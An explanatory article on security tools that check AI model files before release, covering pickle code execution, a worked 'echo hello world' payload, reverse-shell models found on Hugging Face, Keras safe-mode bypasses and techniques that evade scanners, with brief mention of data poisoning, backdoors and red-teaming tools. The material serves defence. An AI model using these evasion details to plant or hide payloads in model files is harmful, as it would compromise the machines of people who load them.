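# Security tools for AI models before release: file scanning, integrity checks and adversarial testing

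## Where security products enter the life of an AI model

Pre-release security tools check an AI model after an organisation downloads or trains it and before it goes into service. Some inspect the model's files for hidden code, or confirm that nobody has altered the files since publication. Others give the working model hostile inputs to see how it misbehaves. Start-ups built many of these tools, and large security companies have been buying the start-ups since 2024, so a product may have a new name and owner.

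### What a model is on disk

A trained model is a folder of files. The weights take up nearly all of the space. They are the numbers that training has adjusted and that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. According to documentation from Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing models, a typical folder also has a small file named config.json that describes the model's structure, such as how many layers it has. Other files hold the default settings for generating text and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model works on. Publishers of large models split the weights across several files. One example in the documentation has 16,060,522,496 bytes in four files, or about eight billion weights at two bytes each.

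The folder for transformers-community's *custom_generate_example*, a demonstration model on the same site, takes up 1.99 gigabytes, of which config.json accounts for only 687 bytes. The folder also contains a 2.51-kilobyte prompt template, which arranges a conversation into the layout the model expects, and a subfolder of program code. Each of these files is a model artifact, a term for any part of a model as shipped, including weights, configuration, tokenizer, prompt template and loading code. Small artifacts deserve as much suspicion as large ones, because an attacker who rewrites the template changes the text that reaches the model in every conversation without touching the weights.

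A model hub is a site where members of the public can publish models and download other people's, so it is more like a video-sharing site than a shop that vets its stock. Hugging Face says its hub has over three million models, each in a folder with a version history that lets users download an exact version and see what has changed since.

Someone who has just downloaded a 16-gigabyte model needs a quick way to check that they have the right data. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from the whole content of a file. With the common SHA-256 formula, it is always 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash. If the hash the downloader computes matches the one the publisher states, the file has arrived intact.

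An attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it. Digital signatures address this weakness. The publisher keeps one key secret and makes a matching key public, then uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from the holder of the secret key. Model signing applies this procedure to a model's files.

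Hashes and signatures can't establish whether a model is any good. In March 2026 the cyber-security agencies of eight governments issued joint guidance on AI supply chains, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The agencies point out that hashes and signatures on a dataset verify it only against its source, so they don't detect changes made before publication. The same holds for models, because a publisher can put a valid signature on a sabotaged model.

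### From download to deployment

Choosing and downloading a model is already risky, because merely opening the file can do harm. A program that uses a model must first turn the stored file back into objects in memory, a step called deserialization. Some formats let the file run code during this step. Pickle, Python's built-in storage format, is notorious for this. In *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, Chhabria cites a 2025 estimate that roughly 45% of popular Hugging Face models still use it. The security product for this stage is the static scan, which inspects the file without loading or running it.

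Hugging Face states on its page *Malware Scanning* that it scans every file for malware each time an owner saves a change, warns users about unsafe files and advises the owner to remove them. A file without a badge has not passed, because its scan may be waiting, running or have hit an error. Hugging Face also shows results from outside scanners, including Guardian, from the security firm Protect AI, and one from JFrog, a company that stores and checks software packages for businesses. However, New Zealand's NCSC and its partner agencies cite research from 2025 in which malicious files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms without the platforms' checks flagging them, which gives buyers a reason to scan again. Chhabria, who used to work on model scanning at the data company Databricks and now works for a company that makes a model scanner, writes that most teams scan the software packages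 they install but do nothing equivalent for models. He gives no count.

Next the organisation may train the model or fine-tune it, which means training an existing model further on its own data. Attackers can use data poisoning at this stage, planting examples in the training data that make the model worse or give it a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The eight governments' agencies report that attackers already do this. They consider prevention often more effective than detection because datasets are so large, and they advise organisations to hold outside data on an isolated system and test it before use. For higher-risk cases they suggest the considerably more expensive step of training several models on different datasets and comparing them, because a model trained on poisoned data may stand out.

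Some vendor products at this stage keep records. In *Secure Every Model You Build, Buy, or Borrow*, HiddenLayer, a specialist firm in Austin, Texas, advertises a "model genealogy" that tracks versions and ancestry. It also sells an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. The company says its product needs no training data, so the product cannot be inspecting that data for poison. The records are useful later, when someone discovers a bad dataset or parent model and has to work out which descendants to withdraw.

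The finished model then goes into a registry, the organisation's internal store, from which its teams and servers fetch models. Somebody can add malicious code while packaging the model or in an installation script that travels with it, or swap a good file for a bad one afterwards. To catch added code, vendors sell scans that run when a model enters the registry. Cisco, the networking company, states that its AI Defense product scans every asset as it enters a private repository, wherever the asset came from. Signatures can reveal a swapped file, since the replacement no longer matches. According to the OECD's catalogue entry *HiddenLayer AISec Platform*, HiddenLayer's product also compares the model's contents, examining layers and tensors, the blocks of numbers inside a model, for unauthorised changes. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, does not vet the entries in its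 catalogue, so this, like Cisco's statement, is only a product description.

All the checks so far concern files, but a model with clean files can still reveal a customer's data to anyone who words the request the right way. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, addresses this by attacking the model before release. The attacks include jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own rules, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model will read. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) describes a platform from the start-up Dreadnode that runs more than 100 known attack methods and ranks the problems it finds by severity. Promptfoo, an open-source tool for the same job, can run automatically whenever developers change their application. Several vendors label their findings with entries from public lists such as MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks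 on AI systems.

Adversarial testing usually covers more than the model itself. In *AI Supply Chain Security*, Palo Alto Networks says that one of its products scans the components and another, AI Red Teaming, attacks the assembled system, including any instructions, tools and data the developers have connected to the model.

At deployment, the remaining danger is that someone mistakenly releases a model that nobody checked, or a different version from the one the testers saw. A policy gate is meant to prevent this by automatically blocking any model that doesn't meet the organisation's release rules. Palo Alto Networks sells one that also checks licences, and advertises a scan response in under 200 milliseconds. For a 16-gigabyte model, that would mean reading 80 gigabytes a second. Many of the quick answers are presumably look-ups of earlier results, since the company also says it has scanned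 over three million third-party artifacts in advance. After release, runtime filters inspect what goes into and comes out of the model while people use it.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Check | Example products and their owners, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and downloading | The file runs hidden code when opened | Static scan | Guardian (Palo Alto Networks); JFrog's scanner |
| Training or fine-tuning | Poisoned data plants a backdoor | Data quarantine and testing; records of origin | HiddenLayer's model genealogy and AI bill of materials |
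| Packaging and registry | Someone adds code or swaps a file | Scan on entry; hashes and signatures | AI Defense (Cisco); HiddenLayer's platform |
| Testing before release | Hostile inputs make the model misbehave | Adversarial testing | Promptfoo (OpenAI); Dreadnode (sale to CrowdStrike pending); AI Red Teaming (Palo Alto Networks) |
| Deployment | An unchecked model goes live | Policy gate | AI Supply Chain Security (Palo Alto Networks) |

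### Why ordinary scanners are not enough

Most companies already own antivirus software and a dependency scanner, but antivirus software can miss malware hidden in an AI model. It mainly looks for the patterns of known malware in the places where malware usually sits. An attacker can split a malicious program into segments and store them among a model's weights or descriptive data. The eight agencies warn that antivirus software "may not typically check" there. Loading or running the model can then reassemble the program, while the model still performs as expected.

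A dependency scanner reads the list of software packages in an application and looks up each name and version in a database of known flaws. A folder of weights from a hub is not on that list, so the scanner does not check it. Source code scanners read the content of files, but they are designed for program text. PyPI's page for *ModelAudit*, an open-source model scanner, lists structures that these tools do not examine, including the individual instructions inside a pickle file and the stored description of a model's operations. A backdoor in the weights consists of numbers that look like the model's billions of other weights, so a code scanner has no malicious line to find.

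HiddenLayer overstates the point when it claims that static analysis does not work on neural networks. The catalogue entry for its own platform lists static analysis among its methods, and every static scan of a model file is a form of static analysis. The tools that fail are those made for other kinds of file. Palo Alto Networks is more careful, calling code scanners essential but not designed to catch backdoors in models. Both companies profit from the gap these tools leave, but government agencies, which do not, confirm the claim about antivirus. VirusTotal (2025), a general malware-checking service, provides some further evidence. When it began showing its results on Hugging Face in October 2025, it announced that it was adding support for three tools made specifically for model files.

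Specialised scanners also have to avoid blocking harmless models. Hugging Face observes in *Third-party scanner*, its page on the JFrog integration, that code inside model weights is not always malicious, so a rule that blocks every file containing code would make this mistake. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a scan that first finds the models that run code on loading, then analyses that code to decide whether it is harmful.

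### Who sells the checks

By autumn 2025, eight security vendors had spent more than $2 billion in 18 months on start-ups that protect companies' AI, according to Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*. Two of those deals matter most for pre-release checks. Palo Alto Networks paid $650 million for Protect AI, whose *ModelScan* page now carries a notice that the purchase is complete. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence for an estimated $500 million to add model validation to its security products.

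Most of the other acquisition money went to products for securing AI already in use. Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 bought CalypsoAI, for defences that work while a model is running. CrowdStrike bought Pangea for detection and response, and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security to monitor how staff use AI. Cato Networks bought Aim Security and Tenable bought Apex Security for similar purposes. An AI security company may therefore sell no products for use before a model's release.

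The acquisitions have continued. Zscaler bought SPLX in November 2025, according to *The Great AI Security Gold Rush* by Security Careers Help. The software distributor Anaconda acquired Enkrypt AI in August 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). In November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy two more companies, Dreadnode and Fiddler, a firm that monitors AI agents. Otto cites Wall Street Journal figures of $95 million and $400 million for the deals. CrowdStrike expects both to close in the last quarter of its 2027 fiscal year.

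HiddenLayer is the main specialist that is still independent. It raised $100 million in September 2026, as Arghire reported in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (2026), and plans to spend the money on protecting AI coding agents while they run.

Promptfoo, one of the best-known tools for attacking language models, has the most awkward owner. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy the company and build its testing into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents, and Promptfoo's project page now describes it as part of OpenAI. OpenAI sells language models, and customers use Promptfoo to compare them with those of its rivals. The tool is still open source under the permissive MIT licence, which gives some protection because outsiders can read and copy the code. Estimates of how many companies use it differ. OpenAI claims over 25 percent of the Fortune 500,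 which would be more than 125 companies, while The Next Web, in *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, puts the number at 30-plus.

The commercial products build on a small set of free scanners. According to JFrog, Hugging Face built picklescan with Microsoft. The security consultancy Trail of Bits maintains Fickling, which can translate a pickle file back into readable Python. Protect AI made ModelScan and sold a commercial version, Guardian, which supports more than 35 file formats. Promptfoo released its scanner, ModelAudit, as open source in March 2026, and Chhabria writes that the paid version runs the same engine behind a hosted interface. The three scanners VirusTotal added are picklescan, ModelScan and safepickle. A buyer who sees several clean results for a model should find out which engines produced them, since products that use the same scanner share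 its blind spots.

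## How a model file can run code when it is opened

Several of the free scanners began as tools for pickle, because opening a pickle file can run code. Python's official documentation of the format, *pickle*, warns that a malicious file can "execute arbitrary code during unpickling". That code can do anything on the computer that the person opening the file could do. No update will remove this danger, because a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of those instructions are designed to call functions.

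### Pickle, instruction by instruction

While Python loads a pickle file, it works like a very simple machine. The machine's memory is a stack, a pile of values, and most instructions put something on top of the pile or take something off. The documentation gives this harmless example of a complete file:

```
cos
system
(S'echo hello world'
tR.
```

SensePost, a security consultancy, traces the stack through each step. The instruction names below come from *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules*, which disassembles a nearly identical file.

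| In the file | Instruction | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cos`, `system` | GLOBAL | Imports the module `os` and puts its function `system` on the stack | `os.system` |
| `(` | MARK | Adds a marker | `os.system`, marker |
| `S'echo hello world'` | STRING | Adds the text | `os.system`, marker, text |
| `t` | TUPLE | Packs everything above the marker into a set of arguments and removes the marker | `os.system`, arguments |
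| `R` | REDUCE | Takes both off, calls the function with the arguments and adds the result | `0` |
| `.` | STOP | Returns the top value and stops | empty |

The function `os.system` runs text as an operating system command, as if someone had typed it into a terminal. At the `R`, the computer therefore prints "hello world", and the 0 means the command succeeded. An attacker only has to replace the text with a command that downloads and starts a program. Newer versions of pickle split the first step in two. They put the names of the module and the function on the stack as text, then use a separate instruction to import the function.

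The call happens before the program loading the file receives anything back, so the payload runs even if nobody gives the model an input. Opening the file only to count its layers or convert it to another format is enough to run the payload.

In the example, the program receives a 0 instead of a model, which a victim would notice. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, avoided this by writing the payload first and the genuine model after it, so that loading still returns the model. They took files from the 4,023 most downloaded model repositories on Hugging Face, inserted code that writes the word "HACKED" to a new file, and loaded the results on their own machines. The code ran for 10,096 of 10,528 files, or 96%. This figure slightly overstates the danger because it includes about 1,900 files in two other formats,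 ONNX and TorchScript, where the victim has to execute the hidden text by hand. The share is 95% for the pickle-based files alone, and missing software libraries explain most of the failures. An attacker can therefore put a payload in almost any pickle file, but still has to get someone to open it.

Harmless files use the same instructions. Pickle stores the name of a function or class but not its code, so rebuilding an ordinary model requires importing the functions and classes named in the file. PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, saves its standard files with pickle, and those files routinely name a PyTorch function that reassembles tensors. A loader that blocked every import would be unable to load most real PyTorch models.

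### Other formats, and when their code runs

Keras, a library for building neural networks that is closely tied to Google's TensorFlow, has a Lambda layer that lets developers put their own Python function into a model, for instance one that applies a formula to all the weights in a layer. Keras saves the function as compiled Python code inside the model file. If nothing restricts the loader, the code runs when the file is loaded, much as with pickle. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found 72 Lambda layers in its survey of Hugging Face, and 15 of the malicious models it identified used one. Whether the code runs also depends on which library the victim uses to load the file. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports that Hugging Face's own transformers library takes only the weights from TensorFlow models and so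 avoids the attack, while loading the same file through the regular library still runs the code.

Even a plain-text configuration file can name code for the loader to import, which has the same effect as the first instruction in the pickle example. In the newer Keras format, config.json lists the model's layers, and a loader that doesn't check them properly will import any function listed as a layer.

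Some repositories go further and include a whole script for the loader to run. PyTorch Hub, which loads models directly from the code-sharing site GitHub, works this way. When Zhao and colleagues studied Hugging Face's datasets library in 2024, it ran a dataset's loading script by default, although Hugging Face planned to make users turn this on themselves. Of 176,386 datasets, 6,578 had a loading script, and nine of those scripts were malicious.

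A cruder attack exploits the way archives are unpacked. Many model files, including standard PyTorch files and the newer Keras format, are ZIP archives containing several files. Each file's name can include a path, and an attacker can write a path that leads outside the destination folder. An unpacking program that doesn't check for this puts the file wherever the path leads, perhaps over a script that runs whenever the user logs in. The planted code then runs some time after unpacking, when the user is probably no longer thinking about the model.

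TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a computation graph, which describes the operations the model performs on its input. Some of the available operations read or write files. They run at inference, when somebody uses the model, not when it is loaded. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack, TensorAbuse, which uses legitimate TensorFlow functions to open files and send network messages during inference. Zhao and colleagues counted 35 uses of risky TensorFlow operations but did not investigate them further, because such operations can't directly run system commands. The operations can still do harm, for example by reading a file of passwords and sending it to an attacker.

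GGUF is a file format for running language models, often on ordinary computers. Besides the weights, a GGUF file can contain the model's prompt template, usually written in Jinja, a small language with loops and conditions. If a Python program fills in the template without limiting what the template can access, the template can call Python's own functions and run commands. This also happens during inference, when the program prepares a conversation for the model. Zhao and colleagues class GGUF as not vulnerable to code injection. That is fair for the stored weights, but the safety of the template depends on the program that fills it in.

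| Format | What can act | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including standard PyTorch files | Any function that the file names | Loading |
| Keras | Lambda layers; functions named in the configuration | Loading |
| ZIP and other archives | Files that land outside the folder | Unpacking, with the planted code running later |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Operations that use files or the network | Inference |
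| GGUF | The prompt template | Inference |

A test that opens a model in an isolated environment and stops once the file has loaded will miss everything in the last two rows.

### What safetensors and weights-only mode remove

Hugging Face developed safetensors to replace pickle for storing weights. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header, which is plain text describing the tensors. The rest of the file holds the tensors' values. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so a loader has nothing to execute.

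Many publishers have switched to safetensors, though many older files remain. In March 2024 Casey and colleagues found that 41% of 22,834 model files used safetensors. They label the other 59% unsafe, but this group includes ONNX and NumPy files, which Zhao and colleagues consider safe from code injection. Zhao's team found in July 2024 that just over 55% of models were pickle-based. Developers keep using pickle partly because safetensors can't store a model's architecture or the state needed to resume an unfinished training run.

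PyTorch's weights-only mode keeps the pickle format and restricts the loader. Python lets programmers replace the routine that looks up the names in a pickle file, and its documentation shows a version with an allowlist of five harmless items. This loader stops with an error at the first instruction in the "hello world" file because `os.system` is not on the list. PyTorch's restricted loader works on the same principle and accepts only tensors and simple values such as numbers.

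How well an allowlist protects users depends on which imports it permits. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* says an allowed import must not be able to run code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch further Python objects, or start another round of deserialization. These conditions exclude some functions that developers often use for legitimate purposes. Python's `getattr`, which reads an attribute, appeared 3,775 times in the models checked by Zhao and colleagues, who found no malicious use of it.

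Safetensors and weights-only mode provide only the weights, which are useless until a program defines the layers they belong to. The remaining risk is small if that program comes from an established library, but if it comes from the same stranger who published the weights, running it is as dangerous as opening an unrestricted pickle file. Digregorio and colleagues make this objection to every weights-only method they examined. Neither measure inspects the weights themselves, which can contain a backdoor that runs no foreign code.

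The switch to safetensors has also given attackers a new target, the service Hugging Face runs to convert older models to the format. Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* reports that HiddenLayer demonstrated that an attacker could hijack any model submitted to the service and use the service to send malicious changes to any repository on the site.

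### Keras safe mode and the limits of safe loading

Digregorio and colleagues investigated whether any format both restores the complete model and is safe to open. They compared the official documentation of five frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five model hubs. For each way of saving a model, they recorded whether the file was enough to rebuild the model and whether it stored code or only a description. They then looked at what protection the developers offered.

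Most of the safer formats limit what they can store, and some hold only weights. ONNX stores a complete model but allows only a fixed set of operations, which suits inference much better than further training. XGBoost can use a plain format because all its models have the same basic structure. Among the hubs, only Hugging Face documented scanning uploads.

Keras safe mode and Skops were both offered as secure ways to load a complete model. Keras safe mode, which is on by default, refuses Lambda layers that contain Python code. Skops, a Hugging Face library for saving scikit-learn models, shows users any unfamiliar types in a file and loads those types only if they approve. Both Keras and Skops describe the model in JSON, a plain-text data format. Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of both and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each, that let an attacker run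 any code.

The first Keras flaw was in the configuration file. The researchers listed `subprocess.run`, a Python function that starts other programs, as though it were a layer of the network. Keras checked little more than whether the name referred to a function before importing and calling it. Version 3.9 fixed this by limiting imports to a small set of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. Because Keras's own functions were still allowed, the researchers then built a model whose Lambda layer called an internal Keras function that turns safe mode off, and used another internal function to load a model without protection. A JFrog researcher had independently reported a related flaw that lets a model download files. The last Keras flaw was simpler to exploit. When a user opened a file in the older HDF5 format with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting without warning.

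Two of the flaws in Skops arose because the security check read some fields in the file while the loading routine acted on others. A user could therefore approve only something harmless, such as Python's integer type, and the file could still reach a function that runs commands. The third flaw was in a feature that generates documentation for a model. If the file was not a ZIP archive, Skops opened it with joblib, a pickle-based loader, without warning the user. The Skops developers fixed all three.

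Google's security team closed the report on the HDF5 problem as infeasible to fix. It told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", adding that it did not speak for the Keras developers. The Keras developers then fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3 by extending safe mode to the older format. Both decisions make sense. The fix stops a known attack, but Google's team also told the researchers that a truly safe mode of this kind "isn't really possible" in Python, and the second Keras flaw, which got round the repair of the first, supports that. An organisation that receives a Keras file from a stranger should keep safe mode on and still open the file on an isolated machine. It should also check which version of Keras it has installed, because releases from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most of the newer ones when the researchers looked.

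Users trust these settings more than Google's security team does. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 people and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. The researchers showed participants short programs that differed in only one setting and asked how comfortable they would be running each.

| Setting | Average comfort, out of 10 | Worried about code execution, out of 53 |
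|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 |

Respondents worried less about PyTorch with its protection off than about Keras with its protection off, though the PyTorch setting allows unrestricted pickle loading. The names may explain this, since "safe mode: off" reads as a warning and "weights only: off" sounds like a technical preference. Scanning by model hubs also reassured respondents, and 39 of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that does it. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, but the jump for Keras is too large to be chance.

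### Malicious models found in the wild

People have uploaded models to Hugging Face that run hidden code, but the published counts mix attacks with tests. JFrog found around 100 malicious models there, most of them PyTorch files, and says it counted only those with real, harmful payloads. Yet JFrog's article also says that most "malicious" payloads are attempts by researchers or bug bounty hunters to show that they can run code. One of its examples opens the calculator on a Mac.

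The model that worried JFrog most came from a user named baller423. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets someone else run commands on it. The connection went to an address belonging to a South Korean research network. Similar models soon appeared from a user named star23, with a notice telling people not to download them. JFrog connected a decoy machine to the attacker's server, but it received no commands before the connection ended a day later. JFrog suspects that researchers created the models. If so, they still put users at risk, because the exploit worked and complaints on one star23 page suggest that some users had run it.

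Zhao and colleagues ran a much wider search, using their scanner, MalHug, for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The site listed 760,999 models in July 2024. The researchers could analyse 705,991 and found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 were pickle-based and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Here too the total includes demonstrations, which the researchers identified by hand and describe as posing no direct harm. Ten of the models came from star23. The file the paper analyses to explain its method comes from an account named MustEr, which JFrog's research team had used to upload a test model. The clearest case of theft in the study was a dataset's loading script that collected passwords and cookies from Chrome and sent them to a remote server.

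Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 model files in isolation with a tracing tool, ModelTracer, and found 14 malicious ones. Nine opened a reverse shell using code that was identical except for the address. Of the other five, which look like tests, three opened a web browser, one listed the contents of a folder and one printed "pwnd!". The reverse-shell code closely matches what Zhao and colleagues found in a star23 model, so the three counts probably overlap and shouldn't be added together. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites another JFrog figure, of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million.

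In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two more pickle files with reverse shells, a case it named nullifAI. The files were broken, but Python runs pickle instructions as it reads them, so a payload near the start can run before the loader reaches the damage. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's entry *nullifAI* treats the case as an attack but lists no victims. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of hearing about them, and picklescan's developers improved its handling of broken files.

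Both documented cases from 2026 were plainly criminal, and neither depended on a model file running code as it loaded. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) reports a campaign, discovered by the security company Bitdefender, that began with a fake security app for Android phones. The attackers used Hugging Face only to host their malware, as they might have used any file-sharing site.

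HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a malicious repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. In May 2026 somebody copied the model's page almost word for word and published it under a similar name. The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that looked machine-made. The page had instructions to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script faked model training while it downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same script, several of them named after popular models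 in GGUF format.

The victims followed the instructions and ran the script themselves. Safetensors and weights-only mode would not have protected them, and neither would a scanner that checks only the weights in the folder.

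## How scanners inspect a model file

In a static scan of a pickle, the scanner goes through the same instructions that Python would carry out and works out what they would do. The "hello world" pickle from the previous section makes a good test case. Suppose an attacker puts it in a ZIP archive, as PyTorch does with its own pickles, and names the archive pytorch_model.bin. A scan would go like this:

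| Step | Result for the example |
|---|---|
| Identify the real format | A ZIP archive |
| Unpack it and find every pickle | One pickle, data.pkl |
| List the instructions | Six, from GLOBAL to STOP |
| Work out the imports | `os.system` |
| Compare them with a list | Forbidden, or at least not permitted |
| Assign a severity | Critical |
| Report | The file, the function and usually the place where the pickle calls it |

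An attacker who wants to hide a payload can try to make any of these steps go wrong.

### Finding the pickle

A file's name does not reliably indicate its format. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, point out that a file ending in .bin can be a ZIP archive containing a pickle, a bare pickle or a TorchScript model. Their tool therefore also checks the first bytes, which differ between formats. ZIP archives, for instance, begin with the letters PK. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 1,266 files on Hugging Face with extensions that suggested pickle but no valid scan result, and found that 580 did not need pickle.

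Renaming a malicious file doesn't seem to help an attacker much. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (*Beyond F1*, 2026) gave five malicious pickle files misleading extensions such as .txt, and ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling all gave the same verdicts as before.

Archives can contain other archives, and a scanner has to stop at some depth. HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Release Notes* (2025) give a limit of three levels for ZIP files. One file can also contain several pickles in a row, or a pickle stored as data inside another pickle. A pickle normally ends with a STOP instruction, so a scanner that quits at the first STOP misses any payload after it. Ali and Case give this as one reason ModelScan missed malicious files in their tests, and nested pickles as one reason PickleScan did.

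Most scanners use their own code to find pickles, while the victim's computer will use PyTorch's. Wherever the two differ, PyTorch may load a pickle that the scanner never found.

### Reading the instructions

Python comes with a module, pickletools, that lists a pickle's instructions without executing them. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub's own scan of imports uses it. For the example, the list looks like this:

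```
 0: c GLOBAL 'os system'
11: ( MARK
12: S STRING 'echo hello world'
32: t TUPLE
33: R REDUCE
34: . STOP
```

The numbers on the left are byte positions in the file. The import is on the first line and the call is at position 33. Other pickles are harder to inspect because REDUCE is only one of several instructions that can run code. Other instructions create an object from a class or restore an object's saved state, and either can call a function.

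With newer pickles, the scanner must also track the stack to know which module and function names an import will use. Qin and colleagues describe a harder case, in which some import instructions contain only a number that Python looks up in a table, and earlier instructions in the same file can change that table. They built two test attacks that work this way, and ModelScan finished scanning both without reporting anything.

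A function can also have more than one name. `os.system` is defined in the `posix` module on Linux and macOS, and in the `nt` module on Windows. A pickle may therefore import `posix.system` or `nt.system`, and a scanner whose list contains only `os.system` would miss both.

### From a match to a report

The scanner now compares the imports with its list. A denylist names forbidden functions and allows all others, while an allowlist names the only functions permitted. The example fails under both, because `os.system` is an obvious function to forbid. In Ali and Case's test, PickleScan, ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit all flagged a payload that used it.

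PickleScan reports its findings briefly. The example in PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* names the archive, the pickle inside it and the forbidden import, then counts the infected files. ModelAudit gives more detail. Chhabria's sample report, on a pickle much like "hello world", rates the finding critical, gives the position of the REDUCE instruction, names `posix.system` and explains why calling it is dangerous. It also warns about a flaw in older versions of PyTorch, which matters only if the user still has one installed.

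Severity ratings reflect the vendor's judgement and can change. In March 2025, HiddenLayer raised its rating for code execution to critical and lowered that for embedded payloads from medium to low.

PickleScan also returns an exit code that other programs can read: 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed. Automated checks should treat a 2 as seriously as a 1, because failed scans are common. In tests by Lan and colleagues, ModelScan did not finish its analysis for 78 of 145 groups of files. The files were synthetic and many were built to be difficult, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary downloads. Still, a release process that checks only for reported malware would have let all 78 groups through.

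### What the lists cost

PickleScan reads pickle, PyTorch, NumPy and Joblib files and relies mainly on a denylist. This suits a model hub, because a scanner that flagged every unfamiliar import would flag many harmless models. But the denylist has to include every dangerous function in every package a victim might have installed, which nobody can manage. *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) describes a search of Python's public package index that quickly found more than 20 packages that could open a reverse shell, many of them missing from the scanners' lists.

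Even a long denylist can fail if it permits one function that fetches others by name. In March 2026, Chhabria's team found that PickleScan permitted such a function. A pickle could use it to obtain any forbidden function, and PickleScan would check only the permitted one. The maintainers have since fixed this.

ModelScan applies the same approach to more formats. Besides pickle files, it checks Keras files for Lambda layers and TensorFlow's SavedModel files for risky operations. By Chhabria's count, it handles about eight kinds of file, compared with about four for PickleScan. ModelScan does not handle GGUF or ONNX.

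Denylists also produce false alarms, because some functions are dangerous in one file and routine in another. Both tools forbid `getattr`, the function that Zhao and colleagues found thousands of times with no malicious uses. Many versions of YOLO, a popular family of models that find objects in images, need it to load. Removing it from the list would spare YOLO users a warning but would also help attackers, who can use it to reach functions still on the list.

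Fickling, from Trail of Bits, instead decompiles the pickle into Python. For the example, an analyst would see a short program that imports `system` from `os` and calls it with the text "echo hello world". This is much easier to read than a list of instructions, and the analyst sees what the function would do as well as its name. With a real model, though, the one line that matters may be hard to find among thousands that rebuild the network. Fickling also works only on pickles, including those in PyTorch files.

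Fickling later gained an allowlist for machine-learning files. To build it, Trail of Bits inspected the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories on Hugging Face and permitted the harmless ones. Most models use the same few imports, so the list can be short. With one line of code at the start of a program, a developer can make Fickling act as a restricted loader, much like PyTorch's weights-only mode. A user who knows that a rejected file is safe can extend the list.

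Fickling has two allowlists, and its ordinary scan uses the far stricter one. Qin and colleagues report that this default list permits only a few of Python's built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`, so the scan flags almost any real model. A buyer who reads a test of Fickling should check which list the testers used.

ModelAudit, from Promptfoo, combines an allowlist for pickles with separate checks for many other formats. It runs offline and doesn't need PyTorch or TensorFlow, so a company can install it on almost any build server. Promptfoo advertises "42+ formats", but that count is generous. Chhabria's published comparison table has 40 rows, including ZIP archives, configuration files and an analysis of how a model's weights are distributed, which are worth checking but are not model formats. Covering more formats also raises the risk of false alarms, because each format has its own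 harmless oddities. Chhabria writes that some ordinary Keras settings looked like injected code, and that an allowlist that works with one version of Python may flag clean models saved with another.

Qin and colleagues tried to avoid the weakness of lists with a scanner, DITTO, that checks how a file uses each function. It uses the victim's own framework to find the pickles, then intercepts them and simulates their instructions without executing any risky ones. It discards the routine steps and uses a language model to judge whether the rest looks like ordinary model loading. For one YOLO model, the language model classified `getattr` as only fetching a standard part of the network, so DITTO did not flag the file.

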